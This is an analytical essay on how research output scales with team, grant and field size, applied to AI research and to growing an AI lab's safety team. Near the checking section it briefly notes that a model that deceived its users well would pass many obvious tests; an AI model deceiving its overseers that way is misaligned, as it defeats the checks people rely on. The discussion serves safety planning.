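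Falling average ability among researchers can also look like crowding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Ekerdt and Wu's argument that this fall explains about half of the apparent effect. If a λ of 0.75 includes it, correcting for it would close half of the gap below 1 and raise λ to nearly 0.9. Only a lab that can recruit equally able people as it expands should use the higher value. Both 0.5 and 0.75 are reasonable values for worked examples, but nobody has measured λ well enough to choose between them.

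### Output and the size of a group

Studies of individual research groups avoid some of these problems because researchers can count each group's members. For *Research groups*, Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015) emailed 2,849 leaders of biology groups at British universities. They analysed the groups of the 398 leaders (about 14%) who replied and had been at the same university for five years. These groups averaged 7.3 members, including the leader, and 22 papers in five years.

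The number of papers rose with group size to the power 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more. The exponent was almost the same (0.56) when Cook and colleagues counted only papers with the group's leader as first or last author, the usual positions for whoever led the work. Larger groups' minor contributions to other people's papers therefore can't explain the result. Group size explained less than 20% of the variation in the number of papers.

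Citations per paper rose slightly, with an exponent of 0.12. Cook and colleagues describe this as diminishing returns too, but it is an average per paper, so any increase is in addition to the increase in the number of papers. Total citations would therefore grow with an exponent of roughly 0.7.

The exponent of 0.57 looks like crowding, but Cook and colleagues give a better explanation. A straight line fits the data as well as a curve:

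papers in five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × (members other than the leader)

Each extra member adds 1.9 papers, whether the group is small or large. Output per person falls as the group grows because the one leader's contribution, about ten papers, is averaged over more people. By this formula, a group of five publishes 17.7 papers and a group of ten publishes 27.2. Two groups of five would publish 35.4, because they have two leaders.

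This comparison may overstate the advantage of small groups. Papers in the sample had 9.3 authors on average, so some of a leader's ten papers probably depended on people in other groups. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that a lab that appoints many more leaders may also have to accept less able ones. Leaders also cost more, and the advantage of small groups disappears if a leader costs at least five times as much as the average group member, though Cook and colleagues think this unlikely in Britain.

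The gain also depends on the new member's role. A postdoctoral researcher added about 3.5 papers over five years and a PhD student about 1.5, while the number of technicians had no significant effect. Support staff may still be useful, since a group might hire them for work that produces few papers but that the others depend on.

The survey also measured group size after the groups had published the papers. A leader who publishes a lot wins more grants and can hire more people, which would make large groups look productive even if the new members contributed nothing. But a head count on one day is a poor measure of a group's size over five years, which would make the relationship between size and output look weaker than it is. The survey can't show which bias is larger.

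### Output and the size of a grant

Fortin and Currie (2013) asked a similar question about money in *Big Science vs. Little Science*. They compared the size of the grants that 374 researchers received from Canada's main funder of natural science in 2002 with what those researchers published over four years. The table shows the exponents relating output to grant size, where 1 would mean that doubling the grant doubled the output.

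| Output | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the researcher's most cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of very highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Returns clearly diminish for papers in the two biological fields and for very highly cited papers in all three fields. The evidence is weaker for total citations, where none of the exponents differs significantly from 1. Grant size never explained more than 28% of the variation between researchers.

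Small grants have a further advantage because results vary so much between researchers that funding a second one is worth more than doubling the first one's grant. The best paper by a researcher with twice the average grant should receive 58% more citations than the best paper by a researcher with an average grant. But two average grants would cost the same, and the pair's best paper would usually be cited slightly more still. Fortin and Currie calculate that the well-funded researcher's best paper would receive 14% fewer citations than the pair's best.

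Large grants probably look more effective than they are, because funders give more to researchers who already have a strong record. Fortin and Currie partly avoided this problem by following the same researchers into the next four years. Researchers whose grants had grown didn't publish more as a result, and past output predicted later output much better than the change in funding did. This suggests that much of the link between money and output reflects who gets the money. But four years may be too short for a larger grant to increase output.

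Money from other sources could make large grants look less effective than they are, even if everyone gets the same amount of it. Suppose each researcher has another $50,000 a year. One whose grant doubles from $25,000 to $50,000 then has only a third more money in total. With an exponent of 0.40, output also rises by about a third, so there would be no diminishing returns to the total budget. Fortin and Currie argue that other funding would change their conclusions only if people with large grants tended to get less of it, which isn't quite right because the exponents compare percentages. Their best evidence that other funding doesn't explain the diminishing returns is that researchers with a second federal grant, which was usually much larger, weren't significantly more productive.

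The wider literature is mixed. *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* reviews 51 studies, including 12 that reach a single conclusion about research teams. Of these, three find increasing returns, three diminishing returns and three constant returns. Two find that productivity rises and then falls, and one is unclear. For whole universities and institutes, nine of 13 studies find increasing returns. A large institution can share a library or an expensive machine among many groups, so universities may benefit from size even if single groups don't. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* describes a minimum useful group size of about five to eight people, with no conclusive evidence of economies of scale.

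*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives the main argument for concentrating money, which is that small grants can't pay for a telescope or a supercomputer. Fortin and Currie's data provide little evidence on this, because they cover fairly small grants for running costs.

The best evidence would come from money or staff that arrived for reasons unrelated to a group's success. Borjas and Doran's study of Soviet mathematicians who moved to the United States comes close, though it covers a whole field rather than individual groups. Their American competitors became less productive, but this may be because the newcomers displaced them from limited jobs and journal space, not because research itself became less efficient. A lab that creates a new post for each recruit would avoid at least the competition for jobs.

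### Do large fields move more slowly?

The most worrying evidence about expansion concerns whole fields. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied 90 million papers in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014. They measured a field's size by the number of papers published per year, not by the number of people working in it.

In larger fields, the most cited papers receive a larger share of citations and their ranking changes less from year to year. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most cited 0.1% of papers received 1.5% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 0.1% received 5.7%. The correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most cited papers and the next year's is about 0.25 in a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in a field that publishes 100,000.

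New papers in large fields also score lower on the disruption index (D). The table gives Chu and Evans's estimates of the share of papers that rank among the most disruptive 5% of all papers, and adds the number of papers each share implies.

| Papers published in the field per year | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 3.6% | 360 |
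| 100,000 | 0.6% | 600 |

Larger fields still produce more highly disruptive papers in total, but the return on each additional paper drops sharply. Between 10,000 and 100,000 papers a year, the exponent is only about 0.2. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because reference lists have lengthened as fields have grown, and their length also affects D.

Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. Readers who can't keep up may judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, which encourages authors to stay close to those papers. New ideas may also arrive too quickly for any of them to hold attention long enough to spread. In 1980, the papers that reached the top 0.1% took a median of nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000. This fits the second mechanism, because ideas that spread gradually from reader to reader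 would take longer.

A field's age could also explain the pattern, because older fields have had more time to settle on their most important papers and have usually grown. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans compare each subject with itself over time and adjust for the calendar year. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would add 0.18, whereas the unadjusted figures differ by 0.49, so size seems to explain only part of the pattern.

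The supplement also supports the idea that crowding changes how people cite. When ten times as many papers were published in electrical engineering, the same author's citations were about 2 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. Experienced researchers changed their habits too, so newcomers learning from a fixed reading list don't fully explain the pattern.

A stable list of famous papers doesn't necessarily mean that a field has stopped advancing. The most cited paper in molecular biology every year since 1982 describes a method for measuring protein, and people cite it because they use the method. Chu and Evans acknowledge that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant over that period. A large field may also consist of many small subfields that are each moving quickly, and the data can't separate them.

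Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, suggest a simpler reason for diminishing returns: people in a larger community have more to catch up on. In their model, researchers advance along a single line of knowledge. Anyone at the front uses their turn to take one step forward, and anyone behind uses it to copy the leader. In the time that each of N researchers has one turn on average, the front advances about √(2N/π) steps, which is 8 steps for a community of 100 and 16 for a community of 400. The proportion of turns that produce something new therefore falls from 8% to 4%.

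This corresponds to a λ of 0.5, even though nobody in the model competes for attention and each step is as easy as the last. It is also the best case. In another version, researchers don't know who is ahead and learn from colleagues at random, and the speed approaches a fixed limit as more people join. Nunn and colleagues point out that the need to keep up could explain some of the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues attribute to ideas getting harder to find.

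The model's main weakness is its assumption that everyone works on the same line of knowledge. Four communities of 100 people working on separate problems would advance 32 steps in total, compared with 16 for 400 people on one problem. Real fields divide into many problems, so growth should reduce each researcher's contribution less than the model implies, as long as newcomers spread out.

### Why a lab may have a different λ

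An exponent λ estimated for an economy or a field may not hold inside one laboratory. Much of the duplication in an economy comes from rival firms that keep their work secret. A lab's managers can see what everyone is doing and stop two groups from running the same experiment, which should raise λ. But if they put everyone on the same problem, the lab could have more duplication than the field.

Estimates based on spending also assume that equipment grows along with staff. Suppose output is proportional to the square root of headcount times the square root of equipment. Doubling both doubles output, so the exponent for the whole budget is 1. Doubling only headcount raises output by 41%, so the exponent for headcount is 0.5. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power for experiments among the inputs that could limit AI research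 in this way. A lab that hires people without adding computing power may therefore gain less than the published estimates suggest.

The exponent λ may not even stay constant within one lab. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory where engineers are trying to speed up production. Adding more engineers, however many, won't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before the next round can begin. A formula with a constant λ above zero implies that enough engineers could do it. Such a formula may work well for an expansion from 100 people to 150 but be badly wrong for an expansion to 10,000.

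Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period. Any fall in output per agent would then come from duplication and coordination, since the field wouldn't have time to become much harder.

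## Do the findings hold for AI research, where AI systems now do part of the work?

Larger teams seem to receive more citations in AI research, as they do elsewhere, but it is unclear whether small AI teams are more disruptive. Wu and colleagues found that smaller teams are generally more disruptive, but computer science was one of the exceptions, and their data left out conference papers. AI research differs from most other sciences in ways that matter to an employer. Its experiments need a lot of computing power, so a researcher who has to wait for chips adds less. A company can also now add research labour without hiring anyone, because AI systems write code and run experiments.

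### How large are AI research teams?

Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) counted the authors on each of about 127,000 papers posted between 2021 and 2025 to the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a website where researchers share papers before peer review. They used an AI system to sort the papers by whether the authors worked at universities, companies or both.

| Authors' employers | Mean authors, 2021 | Mean authors, 2025 | Papers in 2025 |
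|---|---|---|---|
| Academic only | 3.84 | 4.77 | 18,335 |
| Companies only | 4.63 | 7.73 | 2,594 |
| Both | 5.70 | 7.01 | 7,441 |
| Unknown | 4.22 | 5.42 | 16,462 |
| All papers | 4.38 | 5.55 | 44,832 |

Maganur and Kejriwal write that mixed teams were the largest in every year, but their own figures show that company teams were larger in 2024 and 2025. A few papers with very long author lists probably explain this. The reported standard errors imply that the standard deviation of author-list length for company papers rose from about 3 in 2021 to 24 in 2025, three times the 2025 average. The typical company team may therefore have grown much less than the average. A median would better measure typical team size, but the study reports only averages.

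Mixed teams are large partly by chance. Suppose one author in five works at a company and authors team up at random. A two-author paper then has a 32% chance of including both kinds of author, and an eight-author paper has an 83% chance. Mixed papers would have longer author lists even if working with a company never led anyone to expand a team. (In reality, mixed papers were only about a quarter to a third as common as random mixing would produce, presumably because people mostly write with their own colleagues.)

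The growth of the field doesn't seem to explain the growth of its teams. Papers per year rose 3.6-fold, and the average number of authors per paper rose 27%. In Wuchty and colleagues' older data, a subfield with twice as many researchers had teams only about 2% larger. At that rate, a 3.6-fold increase in researchers would make teams about 4% larger. The comparison is loose, because the number of papers can grow faster than the number of researchers.

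Maganur and Kejriwal couldn't identify the employers for 37% of the 2025 papers, so they checked 50 such papers from each year by hand and reassigned the rest in the same proportions. Academic teams were still the smallest in 2025, averaging 5.0 authors, compared with 6.4 for mixed teams and 7.0 for company teams. None of these figures shows how large the standing groups inside companies are.

### Do larger AI teams do better?

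The most detailed evidence on citations comes from research on a single family of language models. The first, BERT, appeared in 2018, and other researchers soon adapted it for purposes such as processing biomedical papers. Cao and Li (2026), in *Constructing BERT Models*, studied 4,208 papers about BERT and the models adapted from it. The papers had an average of 4.2 authors.

After adjustment for year, publication type and several other factors, each additional author was associated with about 7% more citations after one year and 5% more after three. At those rates, a paper with eight authors would have 33% more citations than one with four after one year, but only 20% more after three. Its citations per author would be lower by a third or more in both cases. This matches the earlier finding that early citation counts exaggerate the lead of large teams.

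We can learn little about breakthroughs from these results. The highest count in the data is 25 citations, whether papers had one, two or three years to collect them, so Cao and Li seem to have capped the counts. With such a cap, a model that thousands of people use would have the same citation count as one that 25 papers cite.

Cao and Li also worked out which models built on which, and gave each paper a generation score. Later generations had larger and more experienced teams. Cao and Li report that team size increases by 0.31 authors from the lowest score to the highest, but they seem to have misread a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. The correct figure would be about 37%, or an extra 1.5 authors on a typical paper. Few papers are that far apart, and a generation score one standard deviation higher goes with a team only about 5% larger.

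The burden of knowledge could explain this, since improving on the tenth version of a model requires learning more than improving on the first. But reviewers may also demand more experiments once a field has many similar models, which would require more people even if there were no more to learn.

In *Exploring the Relationship Between Team Institutional Composition and Novelty in Academic Papers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the novelty of 14,812 language-processing papers, each with at least two authors, from three leading conferences between 1979 and 2021. They used software to find the methods, datasets, tools and performance measures that each paper names. A paper's score is the share of pairs of these items that are among the most dissimilar 10% in the whole collection. For example, a paper that names ten items has 45 pairs, and if nine of them are in that 10%, it scores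 9/45, or 0.2. They counted a paper as novel if its score was in the top 10%.

About 5% of company-only papers were novel by this measure, compared with 10% of academic papers and 11% of mixed ones. Adjusting for year, topic and other factors left most of the gap between company-only papers and the other two groups, but made the difference between academic and mixed papers too small to matter. So the study doesn't show that a university gains much novelty by working with a company.

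Each additional author raised the chance that a paper was novel by about 0.9 percentage points, which is fairly large compared with an average of 10%. The underlying score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by only about 0.001 per author. The direction matches older results, in which unusual pairs of journals also became more common as teams grew, at least up to a point.

Because this measure tests only whether two things differ in meaning, a combination that a hundred papers have already used can still count as atypical. The comparison with companies may also reflect what companies choose to publish. If a company keeps its most original methods secret and publishes papers about practical tools, its research would look less novel than it is.

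### Why citations say less about AI research

Citation measures are less reliable in AI than in most sciences, partly because computer scientists rely more on conferences than researchers in any other field. In Cao and Li's data, 76% of the BERT papers appeared at conferences, and only 18% appeared in sources that a widely used university ranking treats as core. A study based on journals would therefore miss most of this work. A study that included conferences and preprints would cover this work, but the same paper may appear first as a preprint and then at a conference, and a database that treats the versions as separate works will split the citations between them.

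The field is also too young for the long citation windows that small teams' papers may need. In Lin and colleagues' analysis, the relationship between team size and the disruption index (D) changed sign after about ten years. The first papers on BERT won't be ten years old until 2028, and most research on today's language models is much more recent. By the time those papers are ten years old, researchers may have stopped using many of the models and have little reason to cite papers about them.

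Citations to a model are also ambiguous. Many people cite BERT because they used it, just as biologists cite a standard method for measuring protein. If they don't also cite the work a model built on, its paper will score as disruptive on D. That may be right for BERT, which replaced many earlier methods, but a modest improvement could also score as disruptive because it was convenient to download.

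Unpublished work is a more serious problem, because no choice of database can fix it. Suppose a company publishes one report on each finished model, with 200 authors, but doesn't publish the experiments that groups of three ran along the way. An outsider would conclude that the company does all its research in huge teams. The reports might also seem mainly to develop existing ideas, even though some of their ideas were new.

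Outsiders also know little about the resources that AI companies put into research. Cunningham and colleagues list data that the companies could reasonably publish, including the number of researchers and engineers at each level of seniority and the computing power used for experiments. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems to help with research. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether a company's larger teams achieve more because of their size or because they have more computing power.

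### Computing power as a second input

An experiment in AI research often consists of training a model, or part of one, and measuring how it behaves, which requires the same kind of chips as the final product. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing for the final training of models it released and 90% for experiments. By another estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Both are outside estimates, but they suggest that salaries are far from the only major expense.

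A simple example shows how waiting for chips can limit the value of another researcher. Suppose each researcher can prepare two experiments a week, each experiment occupies one machine for a week, and the laboratory has 50 machines. Then:

experiments per week = the smaller of 2 × researchers and 50

With 20 researchers, the laboratory runs 40 experiments a week, and each additional researcher adds two until there are 25 researchers and all the machines are busy. After that, hiring more researchers adds no experiments. If AI tools let each researcher prepare four experiments a week, 13 researchers are enough to keep the machines busy, so better tools can make a shortage of computing power worse.

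The example is too pessimistic about the 26th researcher, who might think of a better experiment than the ones already queued or find a way to run it on a smaller model. Some research, such as mathematical theory, hardly uses the machines. But people can't always make up for missing chips, because nobody can learn how a large model behaves after a new kind of training without training one.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other. Whitfill and Wu tested which describes people and computing power in AI research by looking at what happened when their relative prices changed. If the two were close substitutes, companies should switch readily to whichever had become cheaper. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the results were inconclusive. Employers therefore lack a reliable general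 figure for how many chips a new researcher needs.

### What each extra researcher adds to AI software

Software is one of the few parts of AI where economists have estimated the returns to research. They usually measure efficiency, which doubles when a new method needs half the computing power to produce an equally capable model.

The main early work is by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*. They use the same kind of idea production function as Bloom and colleagues and focus on a ratio they call the returns to research effort:

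r = λ / (1 − φ)

Here λ is the duplication exponent, and φ describes how existing technology affects the search for new ideas. If φ is below 1, permanently doubling research effort eventually multiplies the level of technology by 2^r. When technology and effort have both grown steadily for a long time, r is also the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of effort, so it is fairly easy to estimate.

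*GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, cites work by Erdil and colleagues that puts r at about 1.25 for software in areas such as computer vision and chess. Doubling the research effort would then make software about 2.4 times as efficient in the long run (2^1.25). For the US economy, Erdil and colleagues estimate an r of about 0.25, so the same doubling would raise productivity by only about 19%. Additional effort therefore seems to yield much more in software research than in research generally, though less than in chip research, where Bloom and colleagues' figures imply an r of about 5.

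But r doesn't show how much the next hire would add this year. An r of 1.25 could come from a λ of 0.4 and a 1 − φ of 0.32, the values that *GATE* uses to derive its default, or from a λ of 1 and a 1 − φ of 0.8. Doubling the staff immediately raises the rate of progress by 32% in the first case and by 100% in the second.

Erdil and colleagues show why the data rarely separate these possibilities. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for the US economy, research effort and productivity rose together with a correlation of 0.974, which reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three for estimating λ and φ separately. The best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of more than 0.8. From these figures alone, Erdil and colleagues couldn't rule out a λ of 0, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference, though that seems implausible.

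Progress in software can also come in jumps. Programmers have improved the chess program Stockfish continually since 2013, and its efficiency can be estimated by counting every 100 extra rating points as a doubling. Most of the improvements were small, but efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers introduced neural networks. If much of the progress comes from one idea like that, the average return over a decade is a poor guide to the value of the next researcher.

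Erdil and colleagues also warn that computing power for experiments may be a missing input. If a company gave its researchers more chips each year, a study that counts only researchers would overstate how much they contributed to progress. Cunningham and colleagues address this by measuring growth in research effort as the average growth of the inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending.

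Figures in their review allow a rough estimate of the difference. Staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year. The table shows the values of r if staff grew 2.5-fold a year, computing power for research grew as fast as the total stock of chips, and staff accounted for a third of research spending. The calculation uses continuous growth rates and leaves out the computing power spent on AI assistants.

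| Growth in software efficiency per year | r, counting only staff | r, counting staff and computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Counting the chips lowers r by about a sixth. Uncertainty about the rate of progress matters more, because published estimates for language models range from about threefold to about tenfold a year. The lower estimate covers only the first stage of training, while the higher one covers the whole process of developing a model.

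### How much research can AI systems do?

An AI system can contribute to research as a tool that makes a person faster or as an agent that carries out a whole task alone. The research institute Epoch AI compares models using a score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point has made AI research about 9% more productive since companies introduced agents that write code.

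They compare this figure with a threshold of 15%. Above it, better AI would speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and chips. Below it, progress would eventually slow unless companies kept adding them. Compounded over ten points, a gain of 9% per point makes research about 2.4 times as productive, and a gain of 15% makes it about 4 times.

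The 9% is based on AI engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, so it will be too high if they overestimate this. Cunningham and colleagues describe both the data and the model as very uncertain and say the figure has been rising. It is reasonable to conclude that additional people and chips still mattered when they wrote in September 2026, but not to plan on this staying true for several years.

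Some of the limits on human labour also apply to AI labour. An agent runs on chips, which the company could otherwise use for experiments. Agents could also duplicate each other's work, perhaps more than people do if the agents are all copies of the same model and tend to have the same ideas. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI may be good at only some parts of research. They give a lack of "taste", or judgement about what is worth trying, as a reason people could remain the bottleneck.

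A company could test this by giving agents the research questions from unpublished papers, so that the agents couldn't have seen the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers would then evaluate the results. If the agents did all the engineering but the researchers still rejected most of the results, judgement would be a more likely bottleneck than programming.

Such a test would need many papers. It would also need some reviewers who hadn't written them, because authors might be hard to please after answering the same questions in their own way. If agents did fail this way, counting each one as an additional researcher would overstate what it adds, even if it replaced most of an engineer's work on a project.

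### When people have to check the results

If AI speeds up only part of a project, the remaining work limits the overall speedup. Suppose a project takes 30 days of programming and experiments, followed by 10 days in which an experienced researcher checks the results. If AI makes the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 13 days instead of 40, which is about three times as fast. Even if the first part took no time, the project would be only four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about training methods, where AI might greatly improve one component and leave another as the bottleneck. They expect this to produce temporary spurts of progress.

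Checking becomes a more serious problem when agents produce more results than people can read. Without AI, a group that can check ten results a week might produce ten, five of them sound. With agents, it might produce 100, ten of them sound. If the group checks ten of those at random, it will find one sound result on average instead of five, even though it produced twice as many sound results as before.

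An automatic test would help. If it kept all ten sound results and removed 80 of the 90 others, 20 would remain, and the reviewers would find five sound ones among the ten they checked. That would only return the group to where it started. With a perfect test, they would find ten a week. To find more, the group would need more reviewers or enough confidence in the test to stop checking every result.

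Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, because a computer can measure the speed. They expect it to help less with designing the structure of new models, which is harder to check. A claim that a model isn't deceiving its users is probably harder still to check, since a model that deceived people well would pass many of the obvious tests.

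Hiring reviewers is slower than adding agents because a useful reviewer has to know the field well, so the burden of knowledge takes on new importance. AI may reduce how much a newcomer has to learn to run an experiment, but not necessarily how much they have to learn to notice that it is wrong.

### Do AI tools make teams smaller?

If AI can do a junior coauthor's work, research teams will probably shrink. The evidence so far suggests at most a small effect, and most of it concerns the use of AI for writing. In *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 144,930 papers published between 2020 and 2025 in the PLoS and Nature families of journals. They used patterns in wording to estimate how much of each paper's text AI had substantially changed.

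They then matched papers with strong signs of AI-assisted writing to similar papers from the same journal and discipline that lacked those signs. In the PLoS journals, the papers with strong signs had 5.81 authors on average and the others had 6.07, a difference of about 4%. In the Nature journals, the averages were 8.50 and 8.76, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Many papers are misclassified. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of the papers published before ChatGPT would exceed it. If writing styles hadn't otherwise changed, about 5% of later papers would exceed it without any AI assistance. These could make up as much as a fifth of the PLoS papers classed as AI-assisted, and nearly half of those in the Nature journals. Such errors would make any real difference look smaller, which may be why the result for the Nature journals is so weak.

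The study also excludes papers with one author, so it can't detect whether some researchers no longer need a coauthor. Zhang and colleagues cite other work from 2026 that suggests this is happening. Matsui found a rebound in solo papers in several disciplines, and Ben-Zion and colleagues found that teams of authors whose first language isn't English became smaller after the release of ChatGPT. But Hosseinioun and colleagues reported that AI-related resources were shifting towards larger teams. AI might reduce the need for help with writing while still favouring groups with the money and expertise to use it well.

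None of this shows that AI caused the differences. A small team without a native English speaker has more reason to use AI for its writing than a large international one, so small teams may use AI more even if AI didn't make them small. A shorter author list also doesn't mean less work went into a paper, since author lists leave out AI systems.

In Maganur and Kejriwal's figures, the average author list in AI research grew every year from 2021 to 2025, so teams show no sign of shrinking. The list might have grown faster without AI tools, but the figures can't show this.

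### Do they narrow what people study?

AI tools could also draw researchers towards the same topics. Hao and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that scientists who use AI publish more papers and receive more citations, but that scientists collectively study a narrower range of topics. A likely reason is that AI works best where there is already plenty of data, so scientists who adopt it move towards well-studied questions. The study's data cover the natural sciences rather than AI research.

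Research on BERT also became slightly narrower. Cao and Li counted the specialised concepts that a database assigned to each paper, an average of 5.4. Papers with the highest generation score had about 0.9 fewer than those with the lowest. They found no clear change in the number of broader concepts, such as machine learning. The narrowing probably reflects the ordinary specialisation of a maturing subject, since the study covers papers about AI models, not papers written with AI's help.

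In an AI laboratory, the effort of checking results could have a similar effect. If agents produce a hundred usable results a month on problems that a computer can score, and almost none on problems that need human judgement, staff who are rewarded for output will move to the first kind. The laboratory would look more productive while neglecting the questions that are hardest to check. Small independent teams wouldn't prevent this if they all used the same tools and were judged by the same measure of success.

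## What do the findings imply for expanding a lab's safety team?

The research on team size gives a lab no good reason to keep its safety department small. It is more useful for deciding how to divide new staff into projects, and how fast the department can grow before training newcomers takes too much of experienced staff members' time. Any estimate is rough, partly because outsiders don't know how many people labs employ on safety.

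### What the labs disclose

*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, Mint's reprint of a March 2026 column by Bloomberg's Parmy Olson, reports an estimate of 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, about 3.4% of their 11,000 or more employees. Anthropic had 119 of them. The major labs had declined to give Olson their staff numbers, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, which based the estimate on LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles.

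OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic called the estimates too low but again gave no figures. Anthropic said safety was part of the work of all its key teams. The count could be too low because public profiles miss some people, or too high because Glass.ai included temporary fellows and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay for finding flaws.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had little more success when it asked developers directly how many technical staff worked in their safety research teams, in a survey for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Only the Chinese company Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects, including interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), tests for dangerous abilities, and oversight. Anthropic named four areas, and Meta named two teams.

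Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team has published the most detail about its work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe seven areas, from monitoring AI agents to the theory of what counts as an agent, but give no headcount. They say the company's work on severe risks from its most capable models, which their team once largely did itself, now involves a huge number of teams across Google. Counting only their team would therefore miss much of Google's safety staff.

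Reorganisations make it even harder to track a department's size over time. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026. The departing head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was one of two leaders OpenAI had named in its survey response. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

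No lab publishes the average number of authors on its safety papers. The nearest figure is for AI papers from companies in 2025, which had a mean of 7.7 authors. A few very long author lists probably inflate that mean.

The labs say more about whom they want to hire. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) want people who can work well with AI coding agents, cope with uncertainty and take extreme risks from AI seriously. Their hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months. In an advert for a manager of its interpretability team, Anthropic wrote that few things can accelerate the work more than great managers, and that the manager would work closely with a separate research lead. This suggests that a fast-growing team needs people who can lead as well as people who can run experiments, although job adverts tend to oversell the job.

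### Which safety work needs new ideas?

Safety work includes finding new research directions, engineering with known methods, and testing or monitoring every model. Only the search for new directions has novelty as a main goal.

| Work | Example | Success | Likely limits on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| New research directions | Finding ways for people to oversee AI systems more capable than they are | A useful idea, or good evidence that a promising one fails | Experienced leads and computing power |
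| Engineering with known methods | Adding a safeguard to a model already in use | The safeguard works and doesn't damage anything else | How many changes a model can take at once |
| Testing and monitoring | Reviewing every model before wider use | The lab misses few serious faults | The number of models, stages and risks |

Even for open-ended research, a novelty or disruption score would be a poor target, because useful work doesn't always introduce a new idea. In August 2024, the interpretability researchers on Shah and Farquhar's team were focusing on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. After getting mostly negative results on practical tasks, they moved most of their effort elsewhere. Results like these can save other researchers a lot of work.

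In engineering, novelty can be a distraction. Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that the main difficulty was now getting things done rather than knowing what to do. He said he increasingly needed people who would do the obvious thing and make it work, rather than look for the ideal solution and write a paper about it. For example, his team helped build probes, which use a model's internal activity to detect misuse. A probe is useful if it catches misuse with few false alarms, whether or not the method is new.

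Shah also explained why more engineers might not help much. A model such as Google's Gemini must meet perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed and fluency in many languages, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly make it worse in other ways. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. If each new version of a model can include six changes, and each change takes four people to prepare, 24 engineers are enough. More people would then be useful mainly for work outside the model, such as filters on its inputs and outputs, which Shah says are easier to update.

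Testing has a different limit, because the work depends on how many models the company builds. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, internal use and external release) and requires a safety review before a model advances. Suppose a lab builds six models a year and tests each for ten risks at all three stages, with two person-weeks per test. That is 360 person-weeks, or about eight people working 45 weeks a year. Twelve models would need 16 people. With only eight, the lab would have to halve the time spent on each test or skip half the tests.

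Duplication can also be valuable in testing, whereas in research it mostly wastes time. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 of a model's 100 serious faults. A second, equally good and fully independent reviewer would also find 80, but the first would already have found 64 of them. With only 16 new faults, the second reviewer is one fifth as productive as the first, yet the number of missed faults drops from 20 to 4. In practice, the two would probably share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller.

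David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, wants much more of this kind of redundancy. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, he thinks AI companies should have layers of protection like those at power plants and busy airports, so that one human error can't cause a disaster. Shah is less convinced that every model needs the full set of tests, because he expects abilities to improve fairly smoothly from one model to the next. But he agrees that a model's tendency to misbehave can change abruptly, and his company tests for some present-day harms before every launch.

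### Does the advantage of small teams call for a small department?

The studies that favour small teams measure team size by the number of authors on a paper, not the number of people in a department. A department of 120 can run 30 projects of four people each, and nothing in those studies suggests that each project would be less original because the other 29 exist.

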